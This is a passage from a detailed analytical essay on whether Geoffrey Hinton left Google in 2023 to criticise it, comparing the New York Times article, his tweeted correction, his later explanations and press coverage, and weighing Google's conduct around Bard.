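# Did Geoffrey Hinton leave Google to criticize it? The New York Times article of May 2023 and his correction

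## What the New York Times reported and how Hinton replied

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of artificial intelligence. The story, by Cade Metz, was headlined *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*. The same morning Hinton wrote on Twitter that Metz had wrongly implied that he left in order to criticize Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. In two further tweets he softened his complaint somewhat.

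Hinton objected to something readers could reasonably infer from Metz's article, though Metz never stated it. He did not accuse Metz of misquoting him or getting a fact wrong. Four questions are easy to confuse here: what Metz wrote, why Hinton left, why he left when he did, and whether Google had behaved well. Someone who leaves a company to talk freely about a technology may think well of the company, think badly of it, or be undecided.

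### Hinton's career and his post at Google

Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, was 75 when the article appeared. He had spent most of his working life on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units loosely modeled on brain cells. Engineers show such a program examples, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections until the answers improve, so nobody writes out the rules it follows. Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers thought it would work. His supervisor had doubts, and Hinton recalled that their weekly meetings sometimes ended in shouting, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularized backpropagation, a method that works backwards from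 a network's error to find how each connection should change.

In 2012 Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. AlexNet was a neural network that learned to recognize everyday objects from large numbers of photographs. It won that year's ImageNet image-recognition challenge, and much of the field then turned to neural networks. The three founded DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013 for $44 million. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

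Hinton joined Google with the purchase but kept his university work, and CNN described the Google job as part-time throughout its ten years. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* gives his title as vice president and engineering fellow, a senior position. He oversaw the company's research team in Toronto. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2024, after he had left Google, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

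Hinton had talked about the harm AI might do while he still worked at Google. CNN found a 2021 commencement address to the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in which he warned of lethal autonomous weapons. He called that prospect much more immediate and much more terrifying than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off." In 2023 he told Metz that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he obviously no longer thought so.

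### Spring 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine. Google, whose core business was search, answered with its own chatbot, Bard. In March OpenAI announced GPT-4, a stronger model.

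Two weeks after that announcement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed it, and by late May it had more than 30,000 signatures. The Peak's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ has some regrets* attributes a second letter, published in April, to 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society. They called for more work on safety, reliability and ethics but did not ask for a halt.

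Hinton signed neither letter. *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (Allyn, 2023) reports that the pause letter made no sense to him because the research would continue in China if it stopped in the United States. In the interview behind the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he also said that AI would bring far more benefit than risk in the short term, so development should not stop. This is in slight tension with his remark to Metz, which *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) repeats, that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it." He did not claim to have a policy that would reconcile the two. Brown quotes him: "I wish I had a nice, simple solution I could push, but I don't."

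Hinton did not sign the letters, but he had spoken publicly about AI while still at Google. In March, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that Google would be a lot more careful than Microsoft with its AI products. When CBS asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more.

### From the resignation to the article

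Hinton gave Google notice in April. Several outlets, following Metz, wrote on 1 May that he had done so "last month." Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* gives March, which looks like a mistake. On Thursday 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Their discussion was not made public, and Ricker's story in The Verge, *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google with regrets and fears*, mentioned the call but gave no details.

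Hinton gave Metz a long interview at his home in Toronto in late April. The article came out the following Monday, when Hinton was at his other home, in north London, where he had agreed to see another journalist. Lazarus (2023) writes in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for *The Spectator*, that the *Times* broke the news ten minutes before the two met. Hinton also spoke to the BBC that day. The *Times* article was the first of several interviews, and Hinton had arranged at least one of the others before he could have known how Metz would present him.

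Metz reported that Hinton had quit so he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him regretted his life's work. According to Metz, Hinton thought that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft were now in a race that might be impossible to stop. Hinton also feared, Metz wrote, that false images and text would leave people unable to tell what is true, that AI would eliminate jobs and that, further off, systems would outdo human intelligence and run code they had written themselves.

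Hinton qualified the point about regret that same day. When Lazarus asked him about it, he answered, "I don't really have regrets," and said that working on AI had been a wise decision at the time, though it might have turned out to be an unfortunate one. His correction on Twitter was about Google and did not mention regret.

### The correction

Hinton had posted his tweet by 8:48 a.m. New York time, when Ricker added it to The Verge's story. The correction was Hinton's own, not the newspaper's, and each of its three sentences makes a separate point.

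Hinton first complains that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google." He is careful not to write that Metz said so.

In the second, Hinton says, "I left so that I could talk about the dangers of AI," and adds that he wanted to do this without considering how it affected Google. He denies only the motive he says Metz implied, that he left in order to criticize Google. He does not promise never to criticize the company, and discussing the dangers of AI without regard for Google's interests may well lead him to say things that hurt it.

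Hinton writes in the third sentence that "Google has acted very responsibly." Whether he is right depends on Google's record, not on his motives for leaving. He could have left for the reason he gives in the second sentence whether Google had behaved well or badly. He attaches no date or exception to his judgment, although Metz had reported a favorable one that applied only "until last year."

The BBC reported that, speaking the same day, he stressed that he did not want to criticize Google and called the company "very responsible."

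### The follow-up tweets

Most people who know of the correction know only that first tweet. CNN, Popular Science and Smithsonian Magazine reported it but did not include what Hinton wrote next. An article by Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes from two of his subsequent tweets.

Hinton wrote, "Maybe I over-reacted." He explained that when he read the article, he thought it "could easily be interpreted as implying" that he left so that he could criticize Google, and he repeated that this was "certainly not the case." In response to a claim that the *New York Times* was "garbage," he also wrote that the paper was "definitely not garbage" and had "great reporters." He said he "was just correcting a nuance."

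Hinton concedes some of the point in the follow-up, though less than its opening words suggest. In the correction, he writes that Metz "implies" he left Google to criticize it. In the follow-up, he writes that the article could easily be interpreted as implying this, which describes how readers might take the piece and would be true even if Metz had not meant it. He also now treats the matter as a nuance rather than a false picture of his motives. But he does not retract the correction's other two sentences. He gives the same reason for leaving, his denial is if anything firmer ("certainly"), and he does not mention his verdict on Google.

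Someone who read only the first tweet could fairly write that Hinton accused a *Times* reporter of misrepresenting him. The three tweets together support a milder account, in which he thought the article invited a wrong reading, said so sharply, and then acknowledged that he might have been too sharp.

### Google's statement

Google's public response came from Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist. Many outlets printed only the end of it, where Dean says that Google remains committed to "a responsible approach" and is learning about emerging risks "while also innovating boldly." In the fuller version that Prakash printed, Dean begins by crediting Hinton with "foundational breakthroughs" and saying that the company appreciates his decade of contributions. He also points out that Google was among the first companies to publish AI principles. Silicon UK's *Godfather Of AI, Geoffrey Hinton, Quits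 Google* includes a more personal passage, in which Dean says he enjoyed their many conversations over the years and adds, "I'll miss him, and I wish him well!"

Ricker thought Dean was trying to soften the blow. Perhaps he was, but his statement contains little to dispute. Dean does not answer any of Hinton's warnings or explain why Hinton left. The statement is a courteous farewell with a sentence or two of company policy, and it neither supports nor undermines what Hinton wrote on Twitter.

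### What nobody disputed

Google confirmed that Hinton had left. *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, describes his departure as a retirement after ten years.

Hinton wanted to warn people about AI. Metz reported this, and Hinton gave it as his purpose in the same tweet that complained about Metz. He told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle." That phrase usually means exposing an employer, but he went on to describe the danger of machines getting control over people. On Wednesday 3 May, two days after the article, he told the EmTech Digital conference, "I'm sounding the alarm."

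Hinton gave the interview willingly, talking to Metz at length in his home. In the three tweets, he did not disown anything Metz had quoted him as saying.

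## Whether the article implied that he left to criticize Google

Hinton did not dispute any of the quotations in the *Times* article, so if Metz misled readers, he did so in his own prose. Truth or Fiction points out that Metz spread Hinton's remarks through a longer account of Hinton's career and the industry, rather than printing the interview as questions and answers. Many of Hinton's views therefore appear in Metz's paraphrase. Four passages concern why Hinton left.

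### What Metz wrote

Near the top of the article, Metz wrote that Hinton had quit "so he can freely speak out about the risks of A.I." The *Times* used almost the same words when it promoted the article on Twitter. Metz mentioned Google in his sentence only as the place where Hinton had worked for more than a decade, and the motive he gave is hard to tell apart from the one in Hinton's correction. But the word "freely" suggests that something had kept Hinton from speaking freely before, and a reader will want to know what.

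Nearby, Metz wrote that Hinton had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics" that Monday who say technology companies are "racing toward danger" in their push to build products on generative AI. The sentence does not name Google, but readers of an article about a man leaving Google would count it among those companies. "Officially" is an odd word, because Hinton had signed neither of that spring's open letters and the only official thing he had done was resign. The sentence therefore makes his resignation look like the act of joining the critics.

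Metz then wrote that Hinton had signed neither letter and that, before resigning, he had not wanted to "publicly criticize Google or other companies."

In the last passage, toward the end of the article, Hinton says that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology and had held back products that might do harm. Metz writes that Microsoft has since challenged Google's core business by adding a chatbot to Bing, and that Google is "racing to deploy the same kind of technology." Hinton says the companies are in a competition that might be impossible to stop.

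The only words in this passage quoted directly from Hinton are "proper steward." Metz paraphrases him in the first and last sentences and writes the middle one, about Google racing, in his own voice. The middle sentence sounds most like an accusation against the company, and it repeats the word "racing" from the top of the article, where critics say companies are "racing toward danger."

### How a reader gets to the claim

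Taken together, though not individually, the passages could easily lead a reader to conclude that Hinton left Google in order to criticize it. In the article, he quit so that he could speak freely, and the only thing Metz reports him as holding back until then is criticism of Google and other companies. The article also has him joining people who say these companies are racing toward danger, and it describes Google, once careful, as racing.

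Inferring that Hinton left in order to criticize Google is still a mistake, because it treats a condition for criticizing the company as his purpose in leaving. Metz states that Hinton would not criticize Google until he had left, which could be true even if he had retired because he was tired and never criticized the company afterwards. Metz never states that Hinton left in order to criticize Google, which is the claim Hinton denied.

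Metz probably had the condition right, and it probably long predated the resignation. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), a profile that first ran in the *Financial Times*, reports that Hinton on principle never aired grievances about his employer in public. In 2018 he objected to Google's work with the US military. More than 4,000 of his colleagues signed a letter of complaint, but Hinton did not. He raised the matter with Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, who told him he was a bit upset about it too. Bengio, his friend and longtime collaborator, thought Hinton could have spoken out without resigning, but that his "sense of loyalty" ruled it out.

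This does not settle his motive, since someone with a rule against complaining in public might save his complaints for the day he leaves. But in the one dispute that The Irish Times describes, Hinton had already objected inside the company and, by his own account, got what he wanted. The rule would also have kept him from saying anything awkward for Google, including general remarks about AI not meant as an attack on the company.

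Metz's sentence about the letters invites a similar inference. He reports together that Hinton signed neither letter and that he did not want to criticize companies while employed by one. Both statements are true, but a reader will probably conclude that the job kept Hinton from signing. Hinton's own explanation, which he also gave CNN according to Smithsonian Magazine, was that China would carry on regardless. Both reasons may have counted, but Hinton did not cite his job when asked why he hadn't signed.

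### The case that the implication is there

The best argument for the claim in Hinton's first tweet starts from the word "freely" in the article. Metz does not report that Google had forbidden Hinton to talk about AI risk, and Hinton had talked about it on television in March. The only restraint the article mentions is Hinton's unwillingness to criticize Google or other companies while he worked at Google. If that was what kept him from speaking freely, a reader could reasonably conclude that the freedom he gained by leaving was, at least in part, freedom to criticize Google.

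Some readers apparently did conclude that Hinton left to criticize Google. In a comment published that week by the British-based Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the writer recalled that many people had assumed the resignation was "side-eye" aimed at Hinton's employer. But the writer adds that they assumed this before reading the *Times* interview, "or maybe after," which makes the comment considerably weaker evidence that Metz's article implied it. People who knew only that a famous scientist was leaving Google with a warning could have reached the same conclusion without reading the article.

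They also had a precedent in mind: Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, had lost their jobs after clashing with the company. The IET writer made a point of saying that Hinton's departure was not a repeat of that case. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google* connects the two. It borrows Metz's phrase "a growing chorus of critics" for a subheading, calls the departure a sign of a "growing rift" between leading researchers and the companies that employ them, and then describes how Google fired Gebru and Mitchell. Further down, it says that Hinton is leaving "seemingly on good terms" and quotes his praise of the company. This later passage reflects what Hinton said, but it does not fit well with the earlier one, which is roughly what he was afraid people would take from the *Times*.

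### The case that Hinton over-read it

However, Metz stated Hinton's purpose correctly and clearly, early in the article. A writer who wanted readers to think that Hinton had left to attack Google would be unlikely to have included "proper steward" or widened the condition to "Google or other companies." Most of the dangers in the article are also not specific to Google. Fake images, lost jobs and software that runs its own code would be just as worrying if Microsoft or a Chinese laboratory had built the systems.

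The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* is a useful test because its writer, Arion McNicoll, worked from the *Times* article and did not mention the correction. McNicoll quotes the "growing chorus" sentence and keeps the limit on "proper steward." If the article had very strongly implied that Hinton left to criticize Google, the summary should have repeated that claim, but it does not. McNicoll writes that Hinton quit "specifically" so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and attributes the resignation to worries about the technology. This is only one journalist, and a professional summarizer reads more carefully than most people, but it shows that someone could read the whole article without concluding that Hinton left to criticize Google.

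The order of the passages probably made a difference. The article mentions critics and danger at the top, while the praise of Google comes near the end, after many readers will have stopped. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs had more reason to infer that Hinton left to criticize Google than someone who finished the article.

### Weighing the two

"So that I could criticize Google" can mean that Hinton left in order to criticize Google, or that he wanted to be free to criticize it if what he had to say about AI required it. The article supports the second meaning quite strongly, and Hinton hardly disputes it, since he says he wanted to talk without considering the effect on Google. Only the arrangement of the article supports the first meaning. A reasonable person might still infer it, especially from the opening, but would have to overlook Metz's own statement of why Hinton left.

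The follow-up tweets are therefore more accurate than the correction. A reader could take the article to imply that Hinton left to criticize Google, though his word "easily" may overstate his case a little. His first tweet says flatly that the article "implies" it, which wrongly suggests that this is the natural reading of the whole article.

Metz also gave the impression that Hinton no longer thought well of Google's conduct, though this gets less attention. If Google was a proper steward "until last year," readers would naturally infer that it had since stopped being one. The text supports this reading much better than the claim about motive, but the unqualified praise in the last sentence of the correction contradicts it. Yet Metz does not seem to have invented the time limit. Two days later, in remarks quoted by The Irish Times, Hinton told the EmTech Digital conference that Google had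 been "very responsible to begin with" and had little choice once Microsoft released its chatbot.

### Metz and the Times after the tweet

There is no known public reply from Metz to the correction, and no known editor's note or change to the passages in question. Little can be inferred from this, because newspapers print corrections when they get a fact wrong, and Hinton had not accused the *Times* of that. He also called his complaint a nuance, which removed most of the pressure to answer it.

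The newspaper returned to the story on 30 May, when Metz was the guest on an episode of its podcast, The Daily's *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023). The published description presents Hinton as having helped invent a technology and now giving one of the most urgent warnings about it. It does not mention Google. The title still refers to his regrets, which Hinton had by then played down to Lazarus and, as The Irish Times reports, on stage.

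### How other outlets carried the correction

Most people read Hinton's tweeted correction in someone else's summary, and small changes in wording altered what he seemed to be complaining about. *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, covers all three parts of the tweet. It quotes his reason for leaving, reports his denial that he left to criticize Google, and includes his praise of the company, but it does not say that he was objecting to the *Times*.

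A few paragraphs later, DW makes a worse mistake than any Hinton found in Metz's article. It says he told the *Times* that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity." As CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers* makes clear, those words come from the open letter calling for a pause. Hinton had declined to sign that letter.

The Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor is accurate but less detailed. Its reporters write that since announcing his departure Hinton "has maintained" that Google acted very responsibly. They leave out his denial and the *Times* article, so readers don't learn what prompted the praise.

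CNN reported that Hinton did not leave out of a desire to criticize Google "specifically," a qualifier that does not appear in his tweet. The added word allows the reading that he left to criticize AI companies as a group, including Google, and Popular Science in effect printed that reading. Its writer, Andrew Paul, opened by saying that Hinton had quit "to more freely criticize the industry he helped create." Paul then quoted the second and third sentences of the correction as a clarification of Hinton's position, but he omitted the first, which contains the denial, and left his own opening line unchanged.

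Smithsonian Magazine changed Hinton's meaning in Google's favor. Its summary said he left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without it reflecting on the company," which implies that he resigned to protect Google's reputation. Hinton wrote that he wanted to talk without *considering* the effect on Google, which is close to the opposite.

Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* says that Hinton did "refute parts" of the report. To refute something is to show that it is false, and Hinton's tweet doesn't show that anything Metz wrote is false. His tweet is good evidence about his own motive, but "disputed an implication of" would have been the correct description. To its credit, Hypebeast printed the whole tweet underneath, where readers could check.

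Startup Daily's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton pulls the pin with Google* (2023) correctly describes the tweet as a response to "implications" in the *Times* article. But just before that, it says Hinton quit to speak without Google's executives "breathing down his neck." Neither Metz nor Hinton had said anything about pressure from executives.

The columnist Parmy Olson came nearest to the milder account in the follow-up tweets, writing in *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner* that Hinton was "worried that the article suggested" he had left to criticize Google. She calls the tweet telling and argues that many AI scientists keep quiet for fear of damaging their careers. That may well be true, but it is a strange conclusion to draw from Hinton's tweet, since he had already resigned at 75 and Olson herself allows that his prominence might have protected him.

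Prakash's story in *Fortune*, published that afternoon, said Hinton told the *Times* that Google "has been a 'proper steward'" and had acted responsibly. The "proper steward" phrase comes from Metz's article, but Prakash left out the qualifier "until last year." The claim that Google had acted responsibly seems to come from Hinton's tweet, which was a public complaint about the *Times*, but Prakash attributed it to the interview. Readers of *Fortune* therefore could not have known that Hinton disagreed with the article.

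## The reasons Hinton has given for leaving

In the correction, Hinton gave only one reason for leaving Google, which was to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The same day, in London, he told Lazarus that his reasons were "complicated" and listed three. He has answered the question several more times since, and his account has partly changed. By 2025 he was describing his departure mainly as a retirement.

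### What he said in May 2023

The first reason Hinton gave Lazarus was his age. He was 75 and finding technical work harder because "you have to remember all sorts of fine details." He also wanted to tell the public how responsible Google had been, and thought his praise would be "much more credible if I'm not there." Finally, he mentioned self-censorship, or holding back one's views because of one's employer without being told to. He thought this was "inevitable" for anyone who works for an organization.

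Hinton gave the same three reasons to MIT Technology Review, in an interview that other outlets were quoting by 3 May. He was "too old to do technical work," according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor gives the other two reasons. Hinton wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business, and said, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." The third reason was that he had good things to say about Google, and people would find them easier to believe once he had left.

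Brown, who covered the EmTech Digital conference of 3 May, reports Hinton's age as one reason for leaving and a change of mind as another. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. Then PaLM, a Google language model, shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital systems have a large advantage in sharing knowledge, because thousands of copies of one program can each learn something different and pass it on to all the others at once, while people have to teach each other slowly.

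This explains why Hinton was alarmed but not why he resigned, since he could have been just as alarmed while working at Google. His alarm was a reason to leave only if he would have censored himself by staying.

Hinton's wish to praise Google conflicts with the claim that he left to criticize it. He may have been reacting to the *Times* story, which was already out when he spoke to Lazarus. Being able to praise Google more convincingly was probably an advantage he saw in leaving rather than his reason for leaving, since few people would give up a senior job for that. Still, it would be a strange thing to volunteer if he had left to attack the company. According to Lazarus, he had also once left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, but he has not described his departure from Google as a similar protest.

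### What he said in 2025

In June 2025 the host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* asked Hinton why he had left Google. In the transcript published as Metacast's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton says the main reason was that he was 75 and wanted to retire, and jokes that he has "done a very bad job of that." He adds that he was making many more mistakes when he programmed, which annoyed him. He says he left when he did because he wanted to "talk freely at a conference at MIT." MIT Technology Review had organized the conference, so he evidently meant EmTech Digital.

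Hinton told the host that he could have talked about AI safety while he was at Google. The company had encouraged him to stay and work on safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked. But he felt that people at a big company censor themselves. Saying things that would damage the company "just feels wrong to me," he said, even if he could get away with it. He added that his reason for leaving was not that he was "cross with anything Google was doing."

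Earlier in the interview, Hinton said he had taken the job because he wanted several million dollars to provide for a son with learning difficulties and was not going to earn that as an academic. He said that after his ten years at Google, his children had enough money. He did not offer this as a reason for leaving, but it makes his explanation that he was retiring more believable, because his reason for taking the job no longer applied.

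He gave the *Financial Times* a blunter version that September. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment*, quotes him as saying he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on. He said he had worked very hard for 55 years and felt it was time to retire. He then thought, "since I am leaving anyway, I could talk about the risks."

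At the 2025 T-EDGE conference, interviewer Jany Hejuan Zhao began a question by saying that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. "I didn't leave Google just to speak freely," he replied, according to the transcript in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said he had "always planned to retire when I was 75" and was leaving anyway, but had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to someone from the *New York Times* on 1 May.

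These seem to be his latest published explanations. Ma's story appeared in January 2026, but it is a reprint from the previous September.

### Whether the accounts conflict

| Where Hinton spoke | Age and retirement | Freedom to talk about AI risk | Praising Google credibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correction, 1 May 2023 | – | His stated purpose | – |
| *The Spectator*, 1 May 2023 | A reason | A reason | A reason |
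| MIT Technology Review, May 2023 | A reason | A reason | A reason |
| *The Diary of a CEO*, June 2025 | The main reason | The reason for the date | – |
| *Financial Times*, September 2025 | The reason | Something he could do once he was leaving | – |
| T-EDGE, 2025 | A long-standing plan | Not the only reason, and the reason for the date | – |

Hinton mentions his age in every account of his departure except the correction. That was a tweet answering an article about his attitude to Google, so he had little reason to bring up his age. He told Lazarus the same day that his memory for technical detail was failing, so he did not make up the retirement explanation later to play down his warnings.

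Much of the remaining difference comes from conflating why he left, why he left that spring, and what he could do afterwards. Hinton turned 75 in December 2022, and a plan to retire at that age would have let him leave at any time in the following twelve months. His wish to speak freely explains why he resigned in April. He gives two occasions for it, the MIT conference and the *Times* article, but they were two days apart, and resigning once let him speak freely on both. He slightly misremembers the date of the second, because Metz interviewed him in late April and 1 May was the day the article came out.

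Hinton didn't want to say things that might hurt Google while he worked there, even though the company was willing to let him speak. This explains why his statements about speaking freely also seem to contradict each other. In 2023 he said he "can't" discuss safety freely while Google paid him, and in 2025 he said he could have. Both in 2023 and on the podcast, he described a restraint that needed no instruction from Google.

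It is hard to tell how much he held back. On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a public radio interview, is mostly a conversation from January 2023, when he was still at Google. Asked what worried him, he talked about autonomous weapons and criticized governments for funding them. He did not mention AI taking over, and he declined to make predictions beyond about five years. He may have been censoring himself, but it is equally possible that he had not finished changing his mind, which he told the podcast took "a eureka month or two" around the time ChatGPT came out.

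Two of Hinton's explanations still conflict. "I left so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" suggests that he might have stayed if he had not wanted to talk, while "Since I am leaving anyway" means that he would have gone regardless. The T-EDGE answer comes closest to reconciling them, because the word "just" allows that speaking freely was one reason among several.

The *Financial Times* version is probably too strong, because Hinton's age explains why he wanted to stop programming but not why he wanted to discuss AI safety as an outsider. After leaving, he spent much of his time talking about the subject, which is roughly what Google had offered to let him do as an employee.

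Both sets of accounts should be read with caution. The 2023 ones are closer to the event, but Hinton was then trying to get people to heed a warning, and the purpose he gave in the tweet suited that aim. By 2025 he had heard the simpler story repeated for two years, and people who correct an exaggeration often go too far the other way. The reasons he gave Lazarus do not include a long-standing plan to retire at 75, so that detail rests on his later recollection. Otherwise, the 2025 accounts mostly change the emphasis of what he had already said. Retirement goes from one of three reasons to the main one, and the wish to speak freely mainly explains when he left. He no longer gives the wish to praise Google as a reason, although he still defended the company on the podcast.

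### How others have told it since

News outlets immediately reported that Hinton had left for a single purpose. The headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023) says he left "to talk about the tech's potential dangers." On 4 May Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns" about unchecked AI development. This is close to his correction, but his later statements do not support the word "specifically," which excludes his age as a reason. DW had described him as speaking "free of any employment restrictions," which suggests that Google had imposed some. *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* is better because it gives his age as well as his concerns.

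Later in 2023, On the Media host Brooke Gladstone said that Hinton left "specifically so that he could," and a recording of Hinton finished her sentence with "Blow the whistle." The recording closely matches what he had told CNN in May, and again he was talking about AI rather than Google. But it was Gladstone who said this was why he left. A listener who hears only that he left Google to blow the whistle could easily conclude that he was exposing Google, which he had denied.

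The trailer for Hinton's interview on *The Diary of a CEO* also leaves out his main reason for leaving. In it, the host asks why he left and Hinton replies, "so that I could talk freely at a conference." In the full interview, Hinton first says that the main reason was retirement, then mentions the conference to explain the date. The episode's description says that he "left Google to warn people" and that the episode will explain how speaking out got him "SILENCED." Yet in the section on his departure, Hinton says Google encouraged him to stay and work on safety. *The Spectator* had given a fuller account of his motives two years earlier than the trailer did.

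According to another version, still online in 2026, Hinton announced in the *Times* interview that he resigned to discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google." He actually wrote those words in the correction, where he was complaining about the *Times* article. This version gives his purpose in May 2023 accurately but omits the complaint.

Some writers avoid the question of motive by giving only the order of events. The introduction to *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025), a podcast interview, says that he left Google "and began a campaign" to convince people of the danger. *New Heroes: Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a photographer's profile, says he began speaking openly about the risks after he left. The profile's account is compatible with everything he has said about his motives, but it overlooks the warnings he gave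 while still employed. The summary above *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026), a book excerpt that *Fortune* published in June, says Hinton "resigned from Google, warning about the dangers of AI." This could describe his motive or only what he did as he left.

Ma errs in the opposite direction. He writes that media reports had said Hinton quit to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and that Hinton "denied that was the reason." This is a fair summary of what Hinton told the *Financial Times*, but Hinton had given that reason himself in the second sentence of the correction.

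## Whether Google had "acted very responsibly"

Hinton gave no reasons on Twitter for his judgment of Google, but he gave some to Lazarus in London the same day. He said Google had led the field for years and "behaved very responsibly by not releasing chatbots," which it had built long before. Only a leader could hold back like that, he said, and once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, which had paid for the computing, Google had "no choice" but to release its own chatbots.

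This case is narrower than the tweet suggests. It consists of one decision to keep chatbots away from the public and an excuse for reversing it. Hinton did not mention how Google had treated employees who raised concerns, which several of his critics wanted to talk about.

### What "responsibly" has to mean

In the tweet, Hinton did not limit his praise of Google to a particular period, although he had done so in his "proper steward" remark to Metz. If acting responsibly means keeping risky products off the market, Google stopped doing so when it opened Bard to the public in March 2023, several weeks before the tweet.

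The two remarks are compatible if acting responsibly means doing about as well as competitors allow. By that standard, Google acted responsibly both when it held its chatbots back while it was ahead and when it released one under pressure, and it stopped being a steward only in that it could no longer keep the technology to itself.

Hinton said something very similar to the *Guardian* within days of the tweet. *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* (Royle, 2023) quotes him as saying that Google was "behaving as responsibly as you could expect" for a company in a capitalist system. He added that it was legally obliged to serve its shareholders, which was "a very different thing" from trying to do the best for all people. He called himself a socialist and said he did not favor private ownership of "the means of computation." Someone with these views can think Google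 very responsible for a company and still not want companies to control AI. Readers who saw only the tweet would have taken it as much warmer praise.

This standard is very lenient, because it lets a company justify almost any release if a rival has gone first. "No choice" is also too strong, because Google could have left chatbots to Microsoft for a year and accepted the damage to its search business. Company directors generally have more room to make such decisions than Hinton's remark about shareholders implies. He could fairly answer that no large company would have accepted the loss. That is probably true and explains why Google released Bard, but it doesn't show that the release was responsible.

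### Holding back, then releasing Bard

The first half of Hinton's account is well supported. Olson, who thought his praise of Google "only partly true," agreed that the company had withheld LaMDA, a powerful language model, for two years while it worked on making the model safer and less biased. She also credited Google with closing its facial recognition business over fears of misuse. In a Bloomberg report, reprinted by The Star as *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023), employees who were otherwise unhappy with the company also said that before ChatGPT it had been wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of building it into search.

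Google may have held back its chatbots for commercial reasons as well as ethical ones. It made most of its money from search advertising, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have reduced that income. An unreliable chatbot could also have hurt its reputation. Until ChatGPT came out, caution did little harm to Google's business, so its restraint in those years is weak evidence of how it would behave once caution threatened that business.

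Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation published less than two weeks before Hinton's tweet. Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar." Another wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Google launched it anyway. Bloomberg drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, and concluded that the company was giving less priority to its ethical commitments to keep up with competitors. 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is ‘useless’* summarizes the investigation and adds that Google had told its ethics teams "not to get in the way."

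Eighteen people are a tiny share of Google's workforce, and workers who talk to reporters are more likely than most to be unhappy. Testers are supposed to find bad answers, and every chatbot of the time made things up. Olson notes that Google had restricted what Bard could do. So the plane and scuba examples are better evidence that Bard was unreliable than that Google was reckless.

The instruction to the ethics teams is harder to excuse. Competition from Microsoft may explain why Google released a chatbot that spring, but Google itself decided how much say its ethics staff would have over the release, and Hinton's "no choice" argument does not cover that decision. Popular Science mentioned the Bloomberg report directly after his praise of Google but did not point out the conflict.

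### Gebru and Mitchell

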